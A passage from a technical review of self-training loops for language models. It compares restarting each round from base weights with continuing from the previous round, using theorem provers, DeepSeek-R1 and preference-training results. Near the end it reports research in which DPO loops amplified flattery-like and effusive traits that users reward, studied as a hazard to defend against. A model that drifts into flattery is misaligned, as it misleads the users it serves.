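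Removing duplicates across iterations makes a step found in a hundred searches count as much in training as a step found once, so a habit cannot gain weight by recurring. The averaging formula above does not apply to a deduplicated dataset, because it relies on frequently generated answers appearing more often in the data. Polu and colleagues found this global deduplication important for keeping the procedure stable.

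They also found that repeating the human proof steps in every round helped overall, although $\theta_0$ had already trained on them and the repetition caused slight overfitting. The amount of human data is fixed, so its share shrinks as the dataset grows, and it limits drift less than a constant share would. By the last iteration, more than 90% of the training data came from the models themselves. One epoch also takes more training steps on a larger dataset, so later models can move further from $\theta_0$.

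After eight iterations, the rate at which a single search proved a theorem had changed as follows:

| Theorems not used for training | First model | After eight iterations on mathlib |
|---|---|---|
| mathlib, validation set | 56.3% | 62.6% |
| miniF2F competition problems, validation set | 28.5% | 31.3% |
| miniF2F competition problems, test set | 25.9% | 27.2% |

When the loop also practised on synthetic inequalities and 327 textbook and competition exercises, the rate on the miniF2F test set rose to 29.6%.

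The number of training theorems with a proof rose from 17,390 to 19,476, while the average proof shortened from 4.8 steps to 4.0. The search prioritizes goals that seem to have short proofs, so the loop favors short proofs as well as requiring that Lean accept them. That preference evidently persisted through eight restarts.

Polu and colleagues also ran a loop that kept sampling from the first model without retraining it. This loop proved fewer theorems than the retrained models, even after an adjustment for compute. It proved none of the most deeply nested synthetic inequalities, while the retrained models proved six. This is good evidence that retraining helps, but it doesn't show whether each retraining needed to start from $\theta_0$, because the comparison includes no loop that continues training from the previous round's weights.

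### Goedel-Prover: a first batch from another model

In *Goedel-Prover*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to a model that writes a whole proof at once. They first had DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, a prover trained with reinforcement learning, write 16 proofs for each statement. Lean checked the proofs, and the team kept one correct proof per statement, chosen at random if there were several. They then fine-tuned DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-Base on these proofs. Each new prover wrote the next batch, and each round of training started again from the same base model, using the proofs collected so far.

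The prover that generated the first batch therefore never supplied any model weights, though some of its proofs may have remained in the training set to the end. Keeping one proof per statement also prevents easy theorems from counting more than hard ones in training. ReST-EM applies a looser limit of ten solutions per problem.

Lin and colleagues enlarged the set of statements as they went, mainly by translating ordinary mathematics problems into Lean:

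| Iteration | Statements to prove | Statements with a verified proof |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 280,000 | 93,000 |
| 3 | 410,000 | 185,600 |
| 4 | 1,022,000 | 451,200 |
| 6 | 1,022,000 | 471,000 |
| 7 | 1,780,000 | 916,500 |
| 8 | 1,780,000 | 945,400 |

Most of the growth came from new statements. From the fourth to the sixth iteration, while the set of statements stayed the same, the number of proofs grew by only 4%. Restarting from the base model with nearly the same proofs will produce nearly the same model, so the loop depended on a supply of new statements.

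With 32 attempts per problem, the final prover solved 57.6% of miniF2F, compared with 50.0% for the prover that generated the first batch. With 3,200 attempts, the figures were 62.7% and 54.9%. Restarting from the base model clearly did not prevent the final prover from surpassing that earlier one. Whether restarting helped or hurt is unknown, because Lin and colleagues changed the statements, their style and the amount of data between iterations, and none of their experiments isolates the effect of the starting weights.

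Results on ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems, were less favourable. The sixth-iteration prover solved 13.3% of them, compared with 16.0% for the prover trained with reinforcement learning. Adding 104,000 human-written proofs from mathlib to the training data raised the ProofNet score to 15.6%, but lowered the miniF2F score from 56.6% to 54.1%. Either the loop had damaged a skill of the base model, or the base model lacked that skill and the collected proofs did not teach it. In either case, restarting from the base model did not make up for missing data.

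### Rewriting the collection

A growing dataset can also preserve unwanted habits. *Scaling up Multi-Turn Off-Policy RL and Multi-Agent Tree Search* (Xin, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) presents BFS-Prover-V2, a Lean prover that normally continues training from its latest weights. When progress stalls, the current prover solves all earlier problems again, often with shorter proofs. The new proofs replace the whole training set, and training restarts from a base model.

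On its own, this would teach the base model the stalled prover's habits. But Xin and colleagues also discard much of the new data, including the steps the prover was most confident about, because these teach it little and reinforce what it already does. They attribute the stall to an entrenched style of proof, which the restart removes from the weights and the filter partly removes from the samples.

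Scores on miniF2F dropped after each such restart, then recovered and passed the old peak. The restart, the new proofs and the stricter filter always came together, so any of them could be responsible. Xin and colleagues also train a restarted model for three epochs with a learning rate that starts at $2 \times 10^{-5}$, whereas an ordinary round takes one epoch and starts at $5 \times 10^{-6}$. One would expect a restart to need more training if the model has to regain all the progress made since the base model.

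### DeepSeek-R1 as a single large restart

To train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, restarted from the base model but kept filtered answers from a later checkpoint. They first fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning and then trained it with reinforcement learning. They sampled several answers per problem from the resulting checkpoint, kept the correct ones, and removed reasoning that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. They then fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base again on this data instead of continuing from the checkpoint.

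The filtered reasoning data contained about 600,000 examples. About 200,000 more covered writing, factual questions, translation and software engineering, some of them taken from data DeepSeek had used for an earlier model, for a total of 804,745. Training the base model on this data for two to three epochs in batches of 128 takes roughly 12,600 to 18,900 steps, which is ample for fitting the data. A second stage of reinforcement learning followed.

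The scores of the intermediate models show what survived the transfer:

| Test | Before the restart | After the restart | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 74.0% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 95.9% | 95.4% | 97.3% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 63.5% | 64.6% | 65.9% |
| Aider-Polyglot (code editing) | 25.6% | 44.8% | 53.3% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 28.2% | 24.9% | 30.1% |
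| C-Eval (Chinese knowledge questions) | 91.9% | 86.4% | 91.8% |

Mathematics and programming scores held or rose. In a separate run that applied reinforcement learning directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, AIME accuracy had started at 15.6%. Training on the filtered answers alone was therefore enough to reproduce almost everything that the first stage of reinforcement learning had taught on such problems. *DeepSeek-R1* also describes six smaller Qwen and Llama models, with different starting weights, that learned to reason from the same 800,000 examples.

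The large gain in code editing probably came from the added software-engineering data. The losses on factual questions are harder to explain. The restart may have discarded improvements that the samples did not reflect, or supervised fine-tuning may itself lower these scores. The model from the first, small round of fine-tuning also did poorly on both tests, with 17.8% on SimpleQA and 85.7% on C-Eval, which supports the second explanation. Fine-tuning the earlier checkpoint on the same data would have helped to distinguish the two explanations.

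*Qwen-CUA* (2026) describes a process that repeats this pattern to develop a model that operates computers. Every supervised run starts from the same intermediate checkpoint with an updated mixture of data, and reinforcement learning follows. New examples come from stronger teacher models and people as well as from the model itself, so less of the dataset consists of the model's own answers.

### Keeping both the data and the weights

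A model can be trained on a growing dataset without restarting from the base model each round. In *EVO-WAM*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained robot models that generate a video of a task together with the movements that should produce it. A vision-language model checks whether the video shows the finished task, and another model checks whether the movements match the video. Each round adds the accepted sequences to those from all earlier rounds, mixes the combined set in equal parts with recorded robot data, and continues training from the previous round's weights.

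When training continues from the previous round's weights, earlier samples influence the model twice, through the weights they have already shaped and through further training on them. For the robot model Cosmos3, the collection grew from 531 sequences in the first round to 5,005 in the fourth, while the number of training updates stayed at 1,000 per round. Each update used 256 short segments, half of them from generated sequences. If the segments came evenly from the whole collection, training drew on each first-round sequence about 241 times in the first round and 370 times over all four, but on each sequence added in the fourth round only about 26 times. First-round sequences made up 11% of the final collection but 38% of the generated material used in training. Restarting from the base model on the final collection would have reduced their share to 11%.

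This extra weight on early data did not prevent progress. On seven simulated tasks that the base model had not trained on, Zhou and colleagues compared accumulation with training on the latest round's sequences alone. Both versions carried their weights over:

| Generated data in training | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest round only | 26.9% | 58.6% | 60.5% | 57.1% | 53.6% |
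| All rounds | 26.9% | 58.3% | 66.6% | 63.6% | 68.0% |

Each figure comes from 1,400 trials, so chance in the evaluation cannot explain a gap of 14 points, although differences between training runs might explain part of it. If errors build up in both the weights and the samples, training on only the latest data should produce a decline like this one. Old sequences counteract this by keeping the training data varied, and here they did so even though training never restarted from the base model.

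## Experiments that compare restarting with continuing

If restarting keeps the policy close to the base model, it should do worse than continuing on the trained task, especially when rounds are short. If restarting only removes fitting error, it should do as well as continuing on the trained task and better on held-out tasks. Five studies compare the two designs directly, and a sixth uses restarts for one kind of training and continuation for another. They measure accuracy or the strength of a trait rather than each design's KL divergence from the base model, so their evidence on drift is indirect.

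### Transfer to held-out tasks

Singh and colleagues base their claim about transfer on one comparison. They trained PaLM 2-S*, a version of PaLM 2 for code, on APPS with both designs. They tested the models on APPS and on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems that the loop never used. The two designs scored about the same on APPS, but restarting did "substantially better" on HumanEval. We would expect this pattern if restarting removes errors.

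This evidence is limited, though, because it comes from one model and one pair of tasks. At 40% accuracy, a HumanEval score has a standard error of nearly four points from chance alone. The benefit also came from rounds that a developer might have skipped, because the rounds after the first lowered scores on both APPS and HumanEval even with restarts. In this experiment, restarting probably limited the harm from extra rounds but didn't make them useful.

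The restarted models also showed no major loss compared with the base model on any of the 23 varied reasoning tasks in BIG-Bench Hard. This test didn't include models that continued training from the previous round, so restarting may not be the reason.

Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2024) also tested transfer in *B-STAR*. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B for one pass on human-written solutions to MATH problems, then ran self-training loops on 11,500 MATH problems, with 64 attempts at each. They tested the models on MATH and on GSM8K, a closely related task that supplied no training problems.

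Some of their loops filter by the final answer alone. Others add a reward model that rates each step of a solution, and the rating of the worst step counts towards the total. With the threshold they used, a wrong answer can pass if all its steps look good. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the restart before the slash and the continuation after it:

| | Mistral-7B, answer check | Mistral-7B, reward model added | Llama-3.1-8B, reward model added |
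|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (trained task) | 22.8 / 24.2 | 24.2 / 24.4 | 28.2 / 27.2 |
| GSM8K (held-out task) | 40.5 / 42.8 | 46.3 / 46.6 | 60.2 / 55.3 |

The Llama results suggest that restarting removes errors, since its advantage over continuing is one point on the trained task and almost five on the held-out task. Luck in the test set is unlikely to explain the larger gap, because GSM8K has 1,319 test problems and the standard error of such a difference is about 1.9 points. But Mistral-7B shows no such advantage, with or without the same reward model.

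Zeng and colleagues also ran a continuation that kept the optimizer's state (running averages that scale each update) and the learning-rate schedule as well as the weights. With Llama, it scored 59.7% on GSM8K, almost as high as the restart. If damage stored in the weights had caused the 55.3% score of the continuation that kept only the weights, this one should have scored low too. The 55.3% may instead come from resetting the optimizer while keeping the old weights, or from one unlucky run.

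More direct evidence that held-out damage can build up comes from Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Better, Faster*. They restart in every round when they use ordinary fine-tuning, but continue when they use direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains on pairs of answers, here one correct and one incorrect, and makes the correct one more likely relative to the other. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on one task and tested it on a very different one after each round. MedQA consists of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams, and GPQA of hard science questions:

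| Continuation with DPO | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K to MedQA, standard pairs | 52.6% | 48.4% | 41.3% |
| GSM8K to MedQA, improved pairs | 53.5% | 53.6% | 53.5% |
| MedQA to GPQA, standard pairs | 23.7% | 22.6% | 22.5% |
| MedQA to GPQA, improved pairs | 28.8% | 31.7% | 34.6% |

Two rounds of training on GSM8K with standard pairs lowered the model's MedQA score by 11 points, while its GSM8K accuracy stayed between 91% and 92%. Restarting from the base model should remove this kind of damage. Some of the drop may reflect a lost habit of answering multiple-choice questions rather than lost medical knowledge, because GSM8K answers are free-form.

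To build the improved pairs, Zhong and colleagues discard solutions with repetitive reasoning. They also recover failed solutions that had reached the right answer midway, by cutting off the reasoning there and asking for an answer. These changes alone stopped the decline, even though the weights still carried over from round to round. Better data can therefore prevent damage that a restart would only undo afterwards. Their experiments include no restarted DPO loop, so they do not show how much a restart would have helped with the standard pairs.

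On four held-out sets closer to the training tasks, Zhong and colleagues found that the DPO models, which continued from the previous round, generally did better than the models from ordinary fine-tuning, which restarted from the base model. This is only weak evidence against restarting, because the training objective also differed.

### Accuracy and variety on the trained task

In Zeng and colleagues' results, the two designs score almost the same on the trained task. Their MATH test has 500 problems, so the largest gap in the table, 1.4 points, amounts to seven problems. They also ran loops on APPS, using unit tests as the filter, and on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, using known answers. Continuing led by 0.7 points on APPS with each of two Llama models, and restarting led by 0.3 and 0.4 points on ARC-Challenge.

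Error removal predicts near-equality for a trained task, but so does anchoring if each round trains thoroughly enough for the fitted fraction to approach 1. In the mathematics loops, each round had 67,500 training examples, which is more than 500 steps at a batch size of 128.

A stronger test of anchoring is variety. A model that stays close to the base model should keep more of its different ways to solve a problem. Zeng and colleagues measured how often at least one of 32 attempts is correct (pass@32) and how often the 32 attempts contain at least four distinct correct solutions (pass@32-4). The restart again comes before the slash:

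| | Pass@32 | Pass@32-4 |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, answer check | 60.0 / 63.4 | 33.6 / 38.2 |
| MATH, reward model added | 62.8 / 62.6 | 37.4 / 39.0 |
| GSM8K, answer check | 89.9 / 88.9 | 69.8 / 71.3 |
| GSM8K, reward model added | 90.7 / 90.2 | 72.2 / 74.9 |
| APPS, unit tests | 43.9 / 44.3 | 28.2 / 28.0 |

The APPS row is for Llama-3-8B and the others are for Mistral-7B. Neither measure shows that the restart preserved extra variety. On pass@32-4, the restart scored lower than continuing in four of the five rows, by up to 4.6 points. These measures don't isolate variety, because a model that is right more often also produces four distinct solutions more easily. Still, the restart had lower accuracy in these runs and did not make up for it with a wider range of solutions.

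One comparison favours restarting on the trained tasks themselves. *Reasoning-Enhanced Self-Training for Long-Form Personalized Text Generation* trains Gemma 2B to write emails, abstracts, reviews and posts in a particular user's style. The model was first trained on summaries of each user's preferences, which the larger Gemma 7B wrote after being given the expected text. The fine-tuned model then generated new summaries and texts, and those with the top score for similarity to the user's own text became training data. Continuing from the fine-tuned model achieved 96% of the score achieved by restarting from the base model, and scored lower on all four tasks.

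Anchoring would predict the opposite order, because the base model had further to go. The result is consistent with an error stored in the weights that a round of training did not fully overwrite. The fine-tuned model was a poor starting point. Its average score was 0.391, slightly below the 0.398 of a model trained on the expected texts without any summaries, though the difference was not statistically significant. However, the comparison covers a single round, and in the stage before it the model was trained to imitate another model rather than through self-training. The comparison shows that a bad start can hurt, but it gives little evidence about errors that build up over repeated rounds.

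### How short rounds handicap a restart

Koh and colleagues found the largest differences on trained tasks when they ran both designs on 11 combinations of model and dataset. They used Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 2.5 3B and Gemma 7B on questions in science, common sense, logic and mathematics. With STaR's original schedule, continuing instead of restarting raised average accuracy from 73.6% to 79.0%. When each round trained on all correct answers instead of a fixed number, continuing raised it from 67.8% to 78.8%.

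One dataset, CLadder, accounts for much of the first gap. It consists of yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. Restarting scored 53.4% on it, little better than guessing, while continuing scored 94.2%. In the main results, the average gap on the other five datasets is 1.9 points. The following table separates CLadder from the other ten combinations. Its last row compares Koh and colleagues' version of ReST-EM, which restarts, with a STaR variant that continues. Both methods draw several answers per problem.

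| Training data in each round | Ten other combinations, restart / continuation | CLadder, restart / continuation |
|---|---|---|
| STaR's growing schedule | 75.6% / 77.5% | 53.4% / 94.2% |
| All correct answers | 69.2% / 77.3% | 53.8% / 94.2% |
| Several sampled answers per problem | 75.8% / 76.7% | 53.4% / 80.0% |

Without CLadder, the continuation leads by 1.9, 8.1 and 0.9 points. Its score barely changes between the rows, but the restart's score changes a lot, mostly because the rounds differ in length.

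In the first row, round $t$ lasts $40 \times 1.2^{t-1}$ steps. A restarted model has had only those steps since the base model, while a continued model has had the steps of every round so far:

$$40\left(1 + 1.2 + \dots + 1.2^{t-1}\right) = 200\left(1.2^t - 1\right).$$

After ten rounds, the restarted model is 206 steps from the base model and the continued model is 1,038 steps away. The restarted model takes about nine more rounds to reach 1,038. Koh and colleagues gave every method a large budget and reported its best round, so a restarted model had time to catch up, though it used more computation.

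With all correct answers, rounds do not grow in this way, because the size of the dataset limits them. SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, has 800 training problems. In batches of eight, one pass takes at most 100 steps with one solution per problem and 200 with two. However many rounds the loop runs, a restarted model never gets further than that from the base model. The SVAMP scores show the effect:

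| SVAMP | Restart, growing schedule | Restart, all correct answers | Continuation, growing schedule | Continuation, all correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 71.0% | 57.5% | 71.5% | 74.0% |
| Gemma 7B | 87.0% | 67.5% | 87.0% | 87.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 92.5% | 91.5% | 95.0% | 93.5% |

For Llama and Gemma, restarting matches continuing when its rounds can get longer. With short rounds, restarting loses 13.5 points for Llama and 19.5 for Gemma. The best restarted Llama model came from the twentieth round, which lasts almost 1,300 steps. Round length matters less for Qwen because it starts out much better at mathematics and has less to learn.

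This is the clearest evidence for anchoring in any of the comparisons. The anchoring comes from incomplete training, as the mathematics of the fitted fraction implies, and here it hurts the model rather than protecting it. The learning-rate schedule may have made it worse. Koh and colleagues list 100 warm-up steps, during which the learning rate rises to its full value. If the warm-up applies to every round, most of a short round runs at a reduced rate.

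They tuned the other settings on the original STaR and then applied them to every method, which should have helped the restart, if anything. However, they used only one random seed, so some of the smaller gaps may be noise. They also tested each model only on the dataset it had trained on, so the results don't show whether the continued models became less accurate on other tasks.

CLadder may be a special case because a guess passes the filter half the time, while a sound method of reasoning always passes. If the base model rarely uses the sound method, that method is in the same position as behaviour A, with about twice the filter weight of the alternative. STaR's answer hints reduce this advantage because they turn some failed guesses into accepted answers. With a starting share of 1% and a fitted fraction of 0.5, a continuation would use the sound method 99% of the time after 28 rounds,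 when the continued model scored best, while a restart would level off at 2%.

That calculation is only an illustration, since the fitted fraction must have grown over the rounds. Continuing also doesn't guarantee success on CLadder. Koh and colleagues' version of B-STaR and an early form of their own method both continue, and they scored 52.8% and 52.4%. Whether a loop finds the sound method seems to depend partly on sampling details or on luck.

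### Traits under preference training

Roe and colleagues compared the two designs by measuring traits instead of accuracy. In their DPO experiments, the chosen answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the initial model, as if users always preferred the newer version. Another language model then rated how strongly each new model showed the trait, from 1 to 100.

Superstitious optimism and the effusive "bliss" tone grew over the cycles under a wide range of settings when each cycle continued from the previous model, in some runs to an extreme. The traits mostly did not grow when each cycle restarted from the initial model. The one exception combined a constant learning rate with a large dataset in each cycle, and even there the growth stopped after the second cycle. Both settings let one round of training move the model further, so the exception is as expected if restarting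 limits growth because each round ends before the model fully fits its training data, which keeps it close to the initial model.

However, the two loops differed in their reference models as well as their starting weights. DPO penalizes moving away from a reference model $p_{\text{ref}}$, with strength set by a parameter $\beta$. Roe and colleagues used the model at the start of each cycle as the reference, so the restarted loop had an explicit penalty for leaving the initial model, while the continuing loop only had one for leaving the latest model.

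A short derivation shows how much this matters. With unlimited data and complete training, DPO on these pairs leads to

$$p_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \left(\frac{p_t(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

The reference model is part of the solution, so the argument that an exact fit erases the starting point does not apply to DPO. Let $L_t$ be the change in a trait's log-odds since the initial model, and suppose that one round covers a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from the reference to this solution. Then

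$$L_{t+1} = \left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}\right) L_t \;\; \text{(continuation)}, \qquad L_{t+1} = \frac{\alpha}{\beta}\, L_t \;\; \text{(restart)}.$$

Continuing amplifies the trait at any positive $\alpha$, but restarting amplifies it only if $\alpha > \beta$; otherwise it fades. With $\beta = 0.1$, one of the values in these experiments, a restarted round must cover more than a tenth of the distance to amplify the trait. Under the formula, the trait in the exceptional setting could keep growing. It probably stopped because a round with a fixed number of steps can move the model only a limited distance from the initial weights.

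Roe and colleagues suggest restarts as a defence against traits that users reward, such as flattery. The results support this for DPO, but they do not show whether the benefit comes from resetting the weights or resetting the reference model. Testing a loop that continued from the latest weights but kept the initial model as its reference would separate these two effects.

With ordinary fine-tuning on the model's own unfiltered answers, the starting weights made little difference. Roe and colleagues repeated runs in which a trait they call hopelessness had grown, using the same seed model and new random seeds. The trait grew again in 20 of 30 restarted runs and in 16 of 30 continued ones, a difference of about one standard error. When they also retrained the seed model, it grew in none of 30 runs with either design. In runs where the trait grew, the answers often collapsed into repetition,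 such as a string of apologies.

If restarting had pulled these models back towards the initial model, growth should have been rarer with restarts. The samples evidently carried the trait, as they would with a nearly exact fit. Roe and colleagues also trained one model continuously on documents it had written, and no trait grew. Continuing from the latest weights is therefore not enough to amplify a trait. In the DPO experiments, the pressure to amplify traits came from an objective that rewards the difference from the initial model.

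### Later rounds when every round restarts

If each round restarts from the base model with the same settings, models from different rounds can differ only because of their training samples and the randomness of training. Results over several rounds therefore show the effect of the samples, even without a comparison run that continues training the previous round's model.

In ReST-EM, the samples from successive rounds improved the model on MATH, where three rounds scored 1.6 points higher than a single round with triple the data, a difference of about 80 of the 5,000 test problems. On APPS, training on the second round's samples made the next model worse.

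Zhong and colleagues' loops with ordinary fine-tuning show the same contrast between two restarting methods. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on 1,000 worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1. Each later round started again from the original weights and trained on those solutions together with the latest model's own correct ones. Their version of STaR takes one solution per problem, while ReST-EM draws ten and keeps all the correct ones. On MedQA, accuracy developed as follows:

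| Method and model size | Worked solutions only | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR, 1.5 billion parameters | 38.1% | 36.0% | 37.8% | 38.5% |
| STaR, 3 billion | 49.0% | 49.3% | 50.8% | 47.8% |
| STaR, 7 billion | 62.5% | 61.2% | 61.0% | 61.6% |
| ReST-EM, 1.5 billion | 38.1% | 41.6% | 42.8% | 45.5% |
| ReST-EM, 3 billion | 49.0% | 55.2% | 56.3% | 56.5% |
| ReST-EM, 7 billion | 62.5% | 64.2% | 65.3% | 65.3% |

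After three rounds of STaR, the two larger models did slightly worse than models trained on the worked solutions alone. The differences are about as large as the test's standard error of 1.4 points, so they indicate a lack of progress more than a real decline. Adding thousands of the model's own correct solutions to the worked ones brought no benefit. Damage stored in the weights cannot explain this, because every model in the table started from undamaged weights.

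ReST-EM also restarts from the base model in each round, and it gained about seven points with the two smaller models. Its training sets were about eight times as large as STaR's, averaged over the Qwen2.5 models and both training tasks. The larger sets contain more varied solutions and give each round more training steps to move the model away from its initial weights. Zhong and colleagues chose restarts because they expected continued fine-tuning to cause overfitting, but the difference between these two methods came entirely from the data and length of training in each round.
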